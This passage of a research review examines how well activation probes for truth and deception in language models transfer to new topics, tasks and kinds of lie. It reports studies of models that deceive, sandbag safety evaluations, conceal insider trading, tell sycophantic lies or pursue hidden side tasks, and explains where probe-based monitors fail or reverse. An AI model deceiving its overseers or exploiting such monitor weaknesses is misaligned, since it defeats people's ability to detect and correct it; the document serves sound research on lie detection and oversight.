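The relative importance of the two directions changes across the model's layers. Poulis and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their early-layer probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements about cities but reversed negated ones, with an AUROC of about 0 on these from layer 4 to layer 10. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%, so the formula predicts a reversal. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements classified negated ones well. The two-direction structure therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of the model.

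How well a probe transfers also depends on the language model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, for six topics and eight models. The probes transferred on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues argue that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann observed occurs because the language model does not represent truth consistently, not because of the probe. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that probes transferred better in the larger LLaMA-2 models.

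The trend is encouraging, but Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe could meet that standard while making many mistakes. They also read each model at only one layer, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned version, t_P is still about as strong as t_G at that layer, so a later layer might have given better results for the smaller models. An early layer can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. The age of their model is a more likely cause.

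### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder while keeping the subject the same. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts about cities worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five.

A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations did contain usable information about them. But a probe trained on the same kind of statement with only two cities reached 0.57 on them. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues note that they can't rule out an effect of length.

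Some probes transferred surprisingly well. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on single, negated and paired facts about cities. Equations and city facts have little in common apart from being true or false, so this result is some of the best evidence that the model has a shared signal for truth.

Truth probes are sensitive to the text around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, probes trained on the resulting activations pointed in a direction almost at right angles to that of probes trained without the question. At some layers, the probes trained without the question performed much worse when it was present. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail when the same statements appear inside a prompt.

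### From statements to question-answering tasks

A new task is a larger change than a new topic or wording. In 2024, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* tested a logistic regression probe on LLaMA2-7b-chat. The probe was trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. It was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, which involved answering short questions, summarising news and completing passages. Asking the language model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3%.

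The narrow training data is a more likely cause of the drop than the probe's simplicity, because fine-tuning the whole language model on TruthfulQA led to a similar drop, from 79.5% to 56.5%. The study next trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, none of which matched the three kinds in the test. Accuracy on the same eight datasets rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for the difference of means, compared with 64.8% for asking the model. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

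Part of the improvement may come from probes recognising GPT-4-turbo's style rather than truth. The researchers had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false answers for many of the datasets that came with only correct ones. This cue would carry over from one dataset to another just as truth would.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had a language model, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, write all the answers, right and wrong, for seven datasets. They then trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but did not transfer well to or from biology questions or mathematics problems.

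Mixing the tasks did not solve this. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Azizian and colleagues then used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the six directions learned from the others. This also did worse than the seventh task's own probe, so that probe must have used some information that the other six had not learned.

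The word "orthogonal" in the title refers to the angles between probes. Most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, where 0 is a right angle, but the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions exceeded 0.7. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower similarities for school science, biology and TruthfulQA, with no pair of directions above 0.31 in any of five models.

These angles are weaker evidence than the transfer scores. Two random directions in Qwen's space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.4 is a substantial overlap. A low similarity doesn't prove that two tasks use different signals, because *How Language Models Choose Sides* found nearly perpendicular directions when it applied different probing methods to the same data. In Azizian and colleagues' results, similarity explained about 35% of the variation in how well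 probes transferred.

### Detectors that recognise the task

A detector can also score well by identifying the task rather than the error. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied detectors of hallucinations, here meaning content in an answer that the supplied documents don't support. They used RAGTruth, a dataset of human-labeled answers that language models wrote from such documents.

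RAGTruth mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts LLaMA-2 7B wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that uses no activations and labels every text written from structured data a hallucination and everything else correct. The rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version, for ReDeEP, the leading detector.

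Data-to-text prompts are easy to recognise from activations because they contain structured data in JSON, and a linear probe identified them perfectly. Within each task, where recognising the task doesn't help, the version of ReDeEP that had scored 0.73 overall scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text.

All five methods performed close to chance when detectors fitted to RAGTruth were applied to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Logistic regression fell from 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole to 0.51 on SQuAD. Much of the 0.80 probably came from recognising the task, which could not transfer to SQuAD, so its scores within single RAGTruth tasks, between 0.64 and 0.69, are a fairer baseline.

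Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any new detector with crude rules like theirs and with a simple linear probe, and always fitting the detector on one dataset and testing it on another. Few earlier results in this field would have met all three conditions.

### More favourable results

A 2024 survey reached a much more optimistic conclusion. It trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, combining eight probing methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested every probe on every dataset. Among probes reading layer 13 or later, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the test dataset. The best, a difference-of-means probe, recovered about 93%.

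The survey is broader than any of the studies that report failure, with around 25,000 tests, and its results would be hard to explain if probes learned only the quirks of one dataset. However, its scoring is lenient. For most datasets, the survey checked whether the probe scored a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question, which removes the need for a threshold and most of the differences between questions. The measure of recovery also gives credit for guessing. If a probe trained on the test dataset is 75% accurate, a probe trained on other data that is 60% accurate has recovered 80% of that accuracy, and guessing, at 50%, recovers 67%.

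Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by changing the labels. A model's wrong answers often differ from its right ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can learn these differences instead of correctness. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right. For example, if the question asks for Connecticut's capital, "True" is right after "Hartford" and "False" is right after "Boston".

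| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hartford | True | agreement |
| Hartford | False | disagreement |
| Boston | True | disagreement |
| Boston | False | agreement |

Each answer appears equally often with each label, so its length and style don't help the probe predict the label. The added word alone doesn't help either, so the probe has to combine it with information about whether the answer is correct.

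They trained small neural networks on TriviaQA in this way and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels. The table gives the AUROC on the new datasets.

| Model | HaluEval, new labels | HaluEval, ordinary labels | PopQA, new labels | PopQA, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
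| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The new labels did better in five of the six cases, by an average of about 0.05 over all six. On TriviaQA itself, ordinary labels did better for Gemma and Llama. This pattern would be expected if ordinary labels let a probe use shortcuts that only work on the original dataset. It isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, the added word in one case and the end of the answer in the other. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) also call for training data that separates truth from whatever accompanies it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, they found that many of eight earlier probes failed when models adopted personas with false beliefs.

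Bhandari and colleagues also found that neural networks usually outperformed linear probes, and they conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their labels may explain part of this gap. If an activation is the sum of one vector that depends on whether the answer is correct and another that depends on the added word, the average activation is the same for agreement and disagreement. The difference of means is then zero, even if correctness has a clear direction. A linear probe can succeed on these labels only if the language model has already compared the word with the answer.

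The ranking of probes can change between datasets, which makes it hard to choose one in advance. For Qwen, the difference of means was the weakest method on TriviaQA's validation data, with an AUROC of 0.54, but the best on PopQA, with 0.67. The neural network had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.79, but scored only 0.57 on PopQA. Part of the reason may be that models often respond to PopQA's obscure questions by asking for clarification, which the automatic scoring counts as wrong.

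### How tests and baselines produce disagreement

These studies' findings about how probes behave differ less than their titles suggest, and many of the differences come from the standard of comparison. For example, the universal hyperplane study tested two logistic regression probes on the same eight datasets. The one whose training data included examples from those datasets was 79.1% accurate.

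| Standard | Trained on TruthfulQA only (54.4%) | Trained on 41 datasets (69.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with guessing | 4 points better | 19 points better |
| Compared with asking the model | 9 points worse | 4 points better |
| Share of the 79.1% recovered | 69% | 88% |
| The same share after subtracting 50% for guessing | 15% | 66% |

Both probes succeed by Bao and colleagues' standard, which is any score better than guessing. The second also comfortably meets the survey's standard of 80% recovery. Azizian and colleagues compare probes with one trained on the test task, and both fall short of that standard, the second by 10 points. Training on many datasets can therefore help a great deal and still leave a probe scoring below one trained on the test task.

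The choice of test sets matters as much. Bhandari and colleagues tested transfer between three sets of short factual questions. Azizian and colleagues also found good transfer between sets of that kind, but found failures involving biology and mathematics, which Bhandari and colleagues did not test. A new topic with familiar sentence forms is also a much easier test than statements joined by "or". TTPD scored about 94% on the first and 75% on the second.

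The studies also apply "true" to different things. Levinstein and Herrmann used statements that people or programs had written about well-known facts, as did Bürger and colleagues in most of their tests. Azizian and colleagues, and Bhandari and colleagues, used the model's own answers. A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant information, and its activations may then contain signs of uncertainty but no information about which answer is true. Dubanowska and colleagues tested whether an answer agrees with a document, which it can do even if both are wrong. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more plausible false statements, as well as datasets from models' own answers. They found that earlier results partly held up, but transfer to text written by a model remained difficult.

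A low score on a new dataset can be misleading unless it is compared with the score of a probe whose training included that dataset. The difference-of-means probe trained on 41 datasets was 58.5% accurate on Natural Questions and 82.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions. When the training data also included examples from both datasets, accuracy was almost the same, at 58.6% and 83.6%. Natural Questions was hard for this kind of probe even with training examples from it, but showing this required labelling some of those examples.

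## How truth probes fare on lies and deception, and what predicts it

The tests so far mostly measured how well probes distinguish correct statements and answers from incorrect ones. People who monitor language models often worry instead that a model will mislead them while its activations contain the right answer. Detecting this requires training data that separate lying from ordinary error, and such data are hard to build.

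### False statements, lies and attempts to deceive

A model can make a false statement by mistake. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement that the model believes to be false. Such a statement may be true if the model has the facts wrong. A model attempts to deceive when it aims to mislead someone, which it can do without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition because of the philosophical uncertainty around it.

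The assistant that failed to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list could produce several combinations:

| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model represent it as false? | Does the model aim to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads the error and reports success | yes | no | no |
| The assistant reads the error correctly and reports success to hide it | yes | yes | yes |
| The user asks for a tall tale about the list and the assistant writes one | yes | yes | no |
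| The assistant says only that it sent the request, so that the user will assume it worked | no | no | yes |

Suppose a researcher builds a training set about cities. When instructed to inform the user, the model writes "Madrid is in Spain", and when instructed to mislead the user, it writes "Madrid is in Peru". In every deceptive example, the statement is false, the model represents it as false, and the model aims to deceive. None of these is true of the honest examples. A probe could therefore separate the classes perfectly by detecting any one of the three, or just the word "mislead" in the prompt.

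To label lies, researchers also need to know what the model believes. Whether models have beliefs is contested, so researchers use behaviour as a stand-in. von Klinski and colleagues asked the model each question five times, with the model acting as an ordinary helpful assistant, and discarded questions where its answer didn't match the facts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before they pressured it to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoid the problem in their training data by using "contextual" falsehoods, which contradict something stated earlier in the same conversation, such as a report of success after an error message.

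### Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. One of their training sets reuses true facts from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. Each fact appears twice as the assistant's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They left out the end of each fact, so that the model could still have completed it truthfully or falsely. They then trained logistic regression on the activations at the reply's tokens to tell the two copies apart.

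None of the replies in this training set states a falsehood. Each reply appears twice with the same words, and the label records only which instruction came before it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reason that the difference between the two copies should reflect an intention to finish the fact deceptively. It could also reflect the instruction to deceive, regardless of what the model is about to do.

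The probes nevertheless transferred well to held-out deception, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The tests included a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). These tests differ from the training data much more than a new topic would.

Bajwa and Poesio repeated the design in October 2026 with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained five probes, using logistic regression or the difference of means and several ways of combining tokens. On held-out facts, three of the five had an AUROC of 1.000, and the others reached 0.996 and 0.948. They then tried two sets of new scenarios:

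| Test set | What differs between the honest and deceptive versions | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liar (54 examples) | The system prompt; the question and reply are the same | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying (742 examples) | The reply; the system prompt and question are the same | 0.706 |

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the probes did well on AI Liar because it has the same structure as their training data: in both, the system prompt distinguishes honest examples from deceptive ones. A probe that only detected traces of the prompt would do well there but would have no useful signal in Roleplaying. Model size may also matter, since a probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter model. Both explanations may be partly right, and testing one training recipe across several model sizes would help separate them.

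Scores on familiar data did not help in choosing a probe. Difference of means and logistic regression both scored 1.000 on held-out facts, but difference of means did best on AI Liar and logistic regression did best on Roleplaying, in both cases averaged over tokens.

A larger model doesn't always solve the problem. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses Liars' Bench, a benchmark in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sometimes denies knowing answers to hazardous questions, although it has been shown to know them. The benchmark's designers trained a probe on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Its AUROC on these lies was 0.12, meaning that it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer usually ranked the lies as more deceptive, but it caught none of them at a threshold that flags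 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, report a more favourable case, using two Qwen3 models that usually give false answers about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. Probes trained on instruction pairs about unrelated facts, such as the size of the blue whale, could detect many of the false answers. The probes did nearly as well as asking the model to check its own answer for the smaller model, but did worse for Qwen3-32B.

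However, Casademunt and colleagues tried ten wordings of the training instructions and every layer of the model, and chose among them by performance on evaluation data that included answers to ten development questions about the same censored subjects. The result is good evidence that the activations contain a usable signal, but weaker evidence that someone who had never seen a censored answer would have picked the right probe, especially since earlier work had attributed most of the variation in probe performance to the wording of the prompt.

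### Falsehoods told in character

Role-play also separates the kinds of dishonesty. When a developer tells a model to play a flat-earther and the model says the Earth is flat, the statement is false and contradicts what the model says by default, but the model is only following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues count such statements as lies because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. A designer who cares only about deceptive intent could reasonably disagree.

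They collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered about 1,500 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The prompts named the character without saying how to answer. The first author checked that the final answers fitted the roles.

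Most earlier probes separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones when each answer followed its own prompt, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But a probe could do this by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. The conspiracy theorist, for example, says in one version that the Moon landing was faked and in the other that it was real.

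They also built three tests in which truth runs opposite to something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The conversation contains many wrong answers that earned points, which makes another wrong answer more probable than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. To "What is 7+6?", the correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer is "[11]", which follows it.

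The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The scores are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
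| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, affirmed and negated, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compliance results are the most damaging. The dispute about role-play doesn't affect them, since it is hard to think of a useful definition of honesty that makes "[11]" more honest than "(13)". Only one earlier probe ranked the correct answers higher in this test, and its ranking was reversed on the character responses with their own prompts, where it scored 0.20.

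Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. They added questions with an instruction such as "No matter the question, always answer with No". They labelled each answer by whether it was correct, and obeying the instruction always produced a wrong answer. As they acknowledge, the probe's success on the three tests is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove these cues. Its score of 0.98 on characters is better evidence because the training data contained no characters.

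This repair needs no labelled examples from the new distribution, but it requires knowing which misleading cues to remove. Von Klinski and colleagues identified some by studying failures, and there are probably others. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Two targets with the same labels

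Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why ordinary validation can't detect this kind of problem. In the experiments, a system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, using the secret value as the label. For every ally, the secret value equals the answer the model is supposed to give, so a researcher who wanted to detect that answer instead would have the same activations and labels and would end up with the same probe. Validating on held-out ally conversations would not show which of the two the probe detects, because the labels agree there too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

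With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the secret value, so for any probe

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe with a near-zero AUROC for the truth is an excellent detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it deceived every rival. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. The activations still encoded the secret value, since probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations.

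Validation accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well a probe works on prompted deception. Jayabahu wrote several versions of instructions for deceiving rivals and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. On the rival conversations from one version, a probe trained on that version's ally conversations scored 0.080, while a probe trained with a different version scored 0.986. Both probes had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

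Honest examples alone don't determine whether a probe will keep working or reverse when the model deceives, so a probe trained on them need not fail. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the secret, and their probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. In the models whose probes reversed, the reversal appeared only in later layers. Training only on affirmative statements leaves a similar ambiguity, which explains some of the failures on negation.

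Mixing in rivals fixes the problem by making the two labels disagree, but it requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone. Jayabahu notes that a monitor may not have any for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples. In addition, the prompt stated the secret value outright, so a probe might just be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, where the model had to compare two quantities to work out the value, the mixed probe for Gemma-2-9B was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which suggests that it was reading something the model had computed.

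### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ask whether models have one general representation of truth or many narrow ones, and conclude that they have both. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
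| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A description of an action, with a reply that it is or isn't wrong |

Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 claims of each kind except the ethical ones, which came from an existing dataset. It made its false claims by methods such as adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name.

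Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For the one on sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to find its own answers. They then repeated each question with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. If the model switched from its own answer to the expert's, they counted the reply as a lie. The matching honest example used the same question and expert, but the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

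The other dataset, called expectation-inverted, puts true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expects falsehoods here, so Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies. This is a strange use of "lie", but it separates literal truth from what the user expects.

On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and on some earlier tests of insider trading, sandbagging and role-played lying. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

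A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on the expectation-inverted statements, because their labels are reversed, and one that tracked what the user expects would score 1. A score near 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, but some reversal is expected given the labels. Sycophantic lies are more worrying, because the label matches what most people would call dishonest and the model produced the lies itself.

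A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, even though probes trained on one dataset often miss it. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that the model has entirely separate representations of truth. But they trained the combined probe on labelled examples of every kind of data they tested it on. Its success shows that one direction can work for all these datasets, but not that anyone could have found that direction before seeing the sycophantic lies.

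A single direction that works everywhere may not correspond to a single feature of the model. Suppose one kind of truth appears only in the first number of an activation and another kind only in the second. A probe that adds the two numbers will work for both kinds, even though they share no feature. Ying and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for why adding their general direction to a model's activations slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while adding most of the narrower directions increased it.

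To look for narrow directions, they repeatedly trained a probe on all the datasets and removed its direction from the activations. After removing the directions that several datasets shared, they trained new probes on each dataset alone. These were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others. In other experiments, some directions worked for some groups of datasets but not all of them. A probe trained on one dataset may pick up any mixture of these kinds of direction, and you can't tell which mixture from its score on that dataset.

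The mixture also depends on the language model's training. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore stop working after an update, even if the inputs don't change.

### Measuring how far two probes agree

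The angle between two probes is a poor guide to transfer, as the results on question answering showed. Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine similarity with a version that takes into account how much activations vary in each direction. For probe directions w_A and w_B, it is

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues call the measure Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It compares two probes, unlike Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from familiar data.

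A small example shows why the weighting matters. Let w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and suppose that in the test data the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and they vary independently. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes point in nearly opposite directions, but the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes' weights differ only on the second number, which varies much less than the first, so the probes rank most inputs in much the same way.

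Activations in real models have this uneven structure. In Ying and colleagues' data, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 or 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five types of artificial data, the weighted similarity explained at least 95%, and the ordinary cosine between 1% and 55%.

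These figures are impressive, but they describe transfer after the fact. Σ has to come from the test distribution because a direction that hardly varies in the old data may vary widely in the new data. If the variances in the example were swapped, the same two probes would have a similarity of about −1. Estimating Σ requires activations from new inputs, but not labels.

The formula also contains w_B, the probe trained on the test dataset. Training w_B requires labels, and an operator who had it could simply use it in place of the transferred probe. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the weighted similarity is the ordinary correlation between the scores. Since w_B is nearly perfect on the test dataset, it is not very surprising that a probe whose scores closely match w_B's also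 does well there.

The same measure could compare two existing probes on new, unlabelled inputs. Low similarity would be a sign that at least one probe is unreliable on those inputs, but high similarity could mean that both make the same mistakes.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a related result for a much simpler case, a probe trained to tell squares from circles using only red shapes. As with affirmative and negated statements, the probe transfers to blue shapes to the extent that the difference between squares and circles points in the same direction for both colors, and it swaps the two labels if the differences point in opposite directions.

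### Can anyone choose the repair in advance?

Choosing the repair that performs best on familiar data can favour the wrong one. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) examined a setting that makes a probe rely less on the spread of its training data. On TruthfulQA, increasing this setting from 0.9 to 1.0 lowered AUROC on the original language model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on other models from 0.81 to 0.82. Someone validating only on the original model would have rejected the change. The gain was tiny, and the study concerns transfer between models rather than between kinds of lie, but the same conflict could arise for any change of distribution.

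Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve transfer by restricting which activation directions the probe can use. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the Roleplaying scenarios, then tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. To choose the directions, they computed the principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then searched the first 100 for a small subset on which a probe would transfer well.

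One of Yoo and Skapars' methods added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from Roleplaying. Their other method used no examples from the new dataset. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating given, 6 out of 10, in two separate runs.

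| Method | Labels from the new dataset? | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on all activations | no | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | no | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by AUROC on the new dataset | yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the new dataset | yes | 0.936 | 0.869 |

When labels guided the choice of components, 8 to 15 were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new dataset. So Roleplaying contained the necessary information, but the ordinary probe had relied on other features. Choosing the components that the ordinary probe weighted most did no better than using all the activations.

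Using the language model's choices closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided probe on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. On a third test set, also about insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to compare methods. This is one of the few repairs available before any new data arrive. But the evidence comes from one language model and one training set, and the repair helped least on sandbagging, where the ordinary probe transferred worst.

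Al Zami and colleagues tested another approach that needs no labelled lies. The model plays deceptive and honest characters, and the probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activations in the two kinds of role. An earlier version of this direction scored only 0.148 on the lies about hazardous knowledge, at the layer the benchmark uses. Nearly all of those lies were denials of knowledge, so Al Zami and colleagues added characters who falsely deny knowing things, along with honest counterparts.

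The score improved, but mainly because the new direction responded to the wording of a denial. The dataset includes 190 replies by Llama with exactly the same wording, "I do not know the answer", of which 78 are lies. At the middle layer, the directions based on characters separated these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions can by chance. Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two of four models and narrowly on a third. Neither repair used labelled lies, but both depended on the dataset, because the new characters were a response to the kind of lie it contains and the scripted denials used its prompt template.

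Training a probe on broader data requires fewer assumptions about what the next lie will look like. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including role-play, misreported tool results and follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?". Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on software agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, its AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agents' actions. Performance generally improved with more training data.

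They also compared two models that gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, one honestly and the other as a lie. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. This result is unusually strong because the text alone can't reveal which model is lying, and the training data consisted mainly of falsehoods that the conversation itself exposes.

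The training data didn't need to include the test environments, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did tailor a question to them. After each action, they added this question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". For SHADE-Arena, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not request. On BashArena, less specific questions produced false alarms in long tasks, so they asked whether the agent had taken actions "towards a hidden side task". That question suits an operator who already suspects a hidden side task, but it may work less well for other forms of misconduct.

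A few examples of a new kind of deception may be enough to train a probe for it. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on between one and ten dishonest replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Adding 340 honest replies, instead of using equal numbers of each, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by an average of 0.055. Honest examples are plentiful, so this improvement is easy to make. Adding harmless examples helped much less when the test data came from a different source than the training data. In a parallel experiment on spam, they trained probes on emails and tested them on text messages. Extra harmless emails raised AUROC by only 0.012, and recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 3 percentage points.

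## Finding truth without labels

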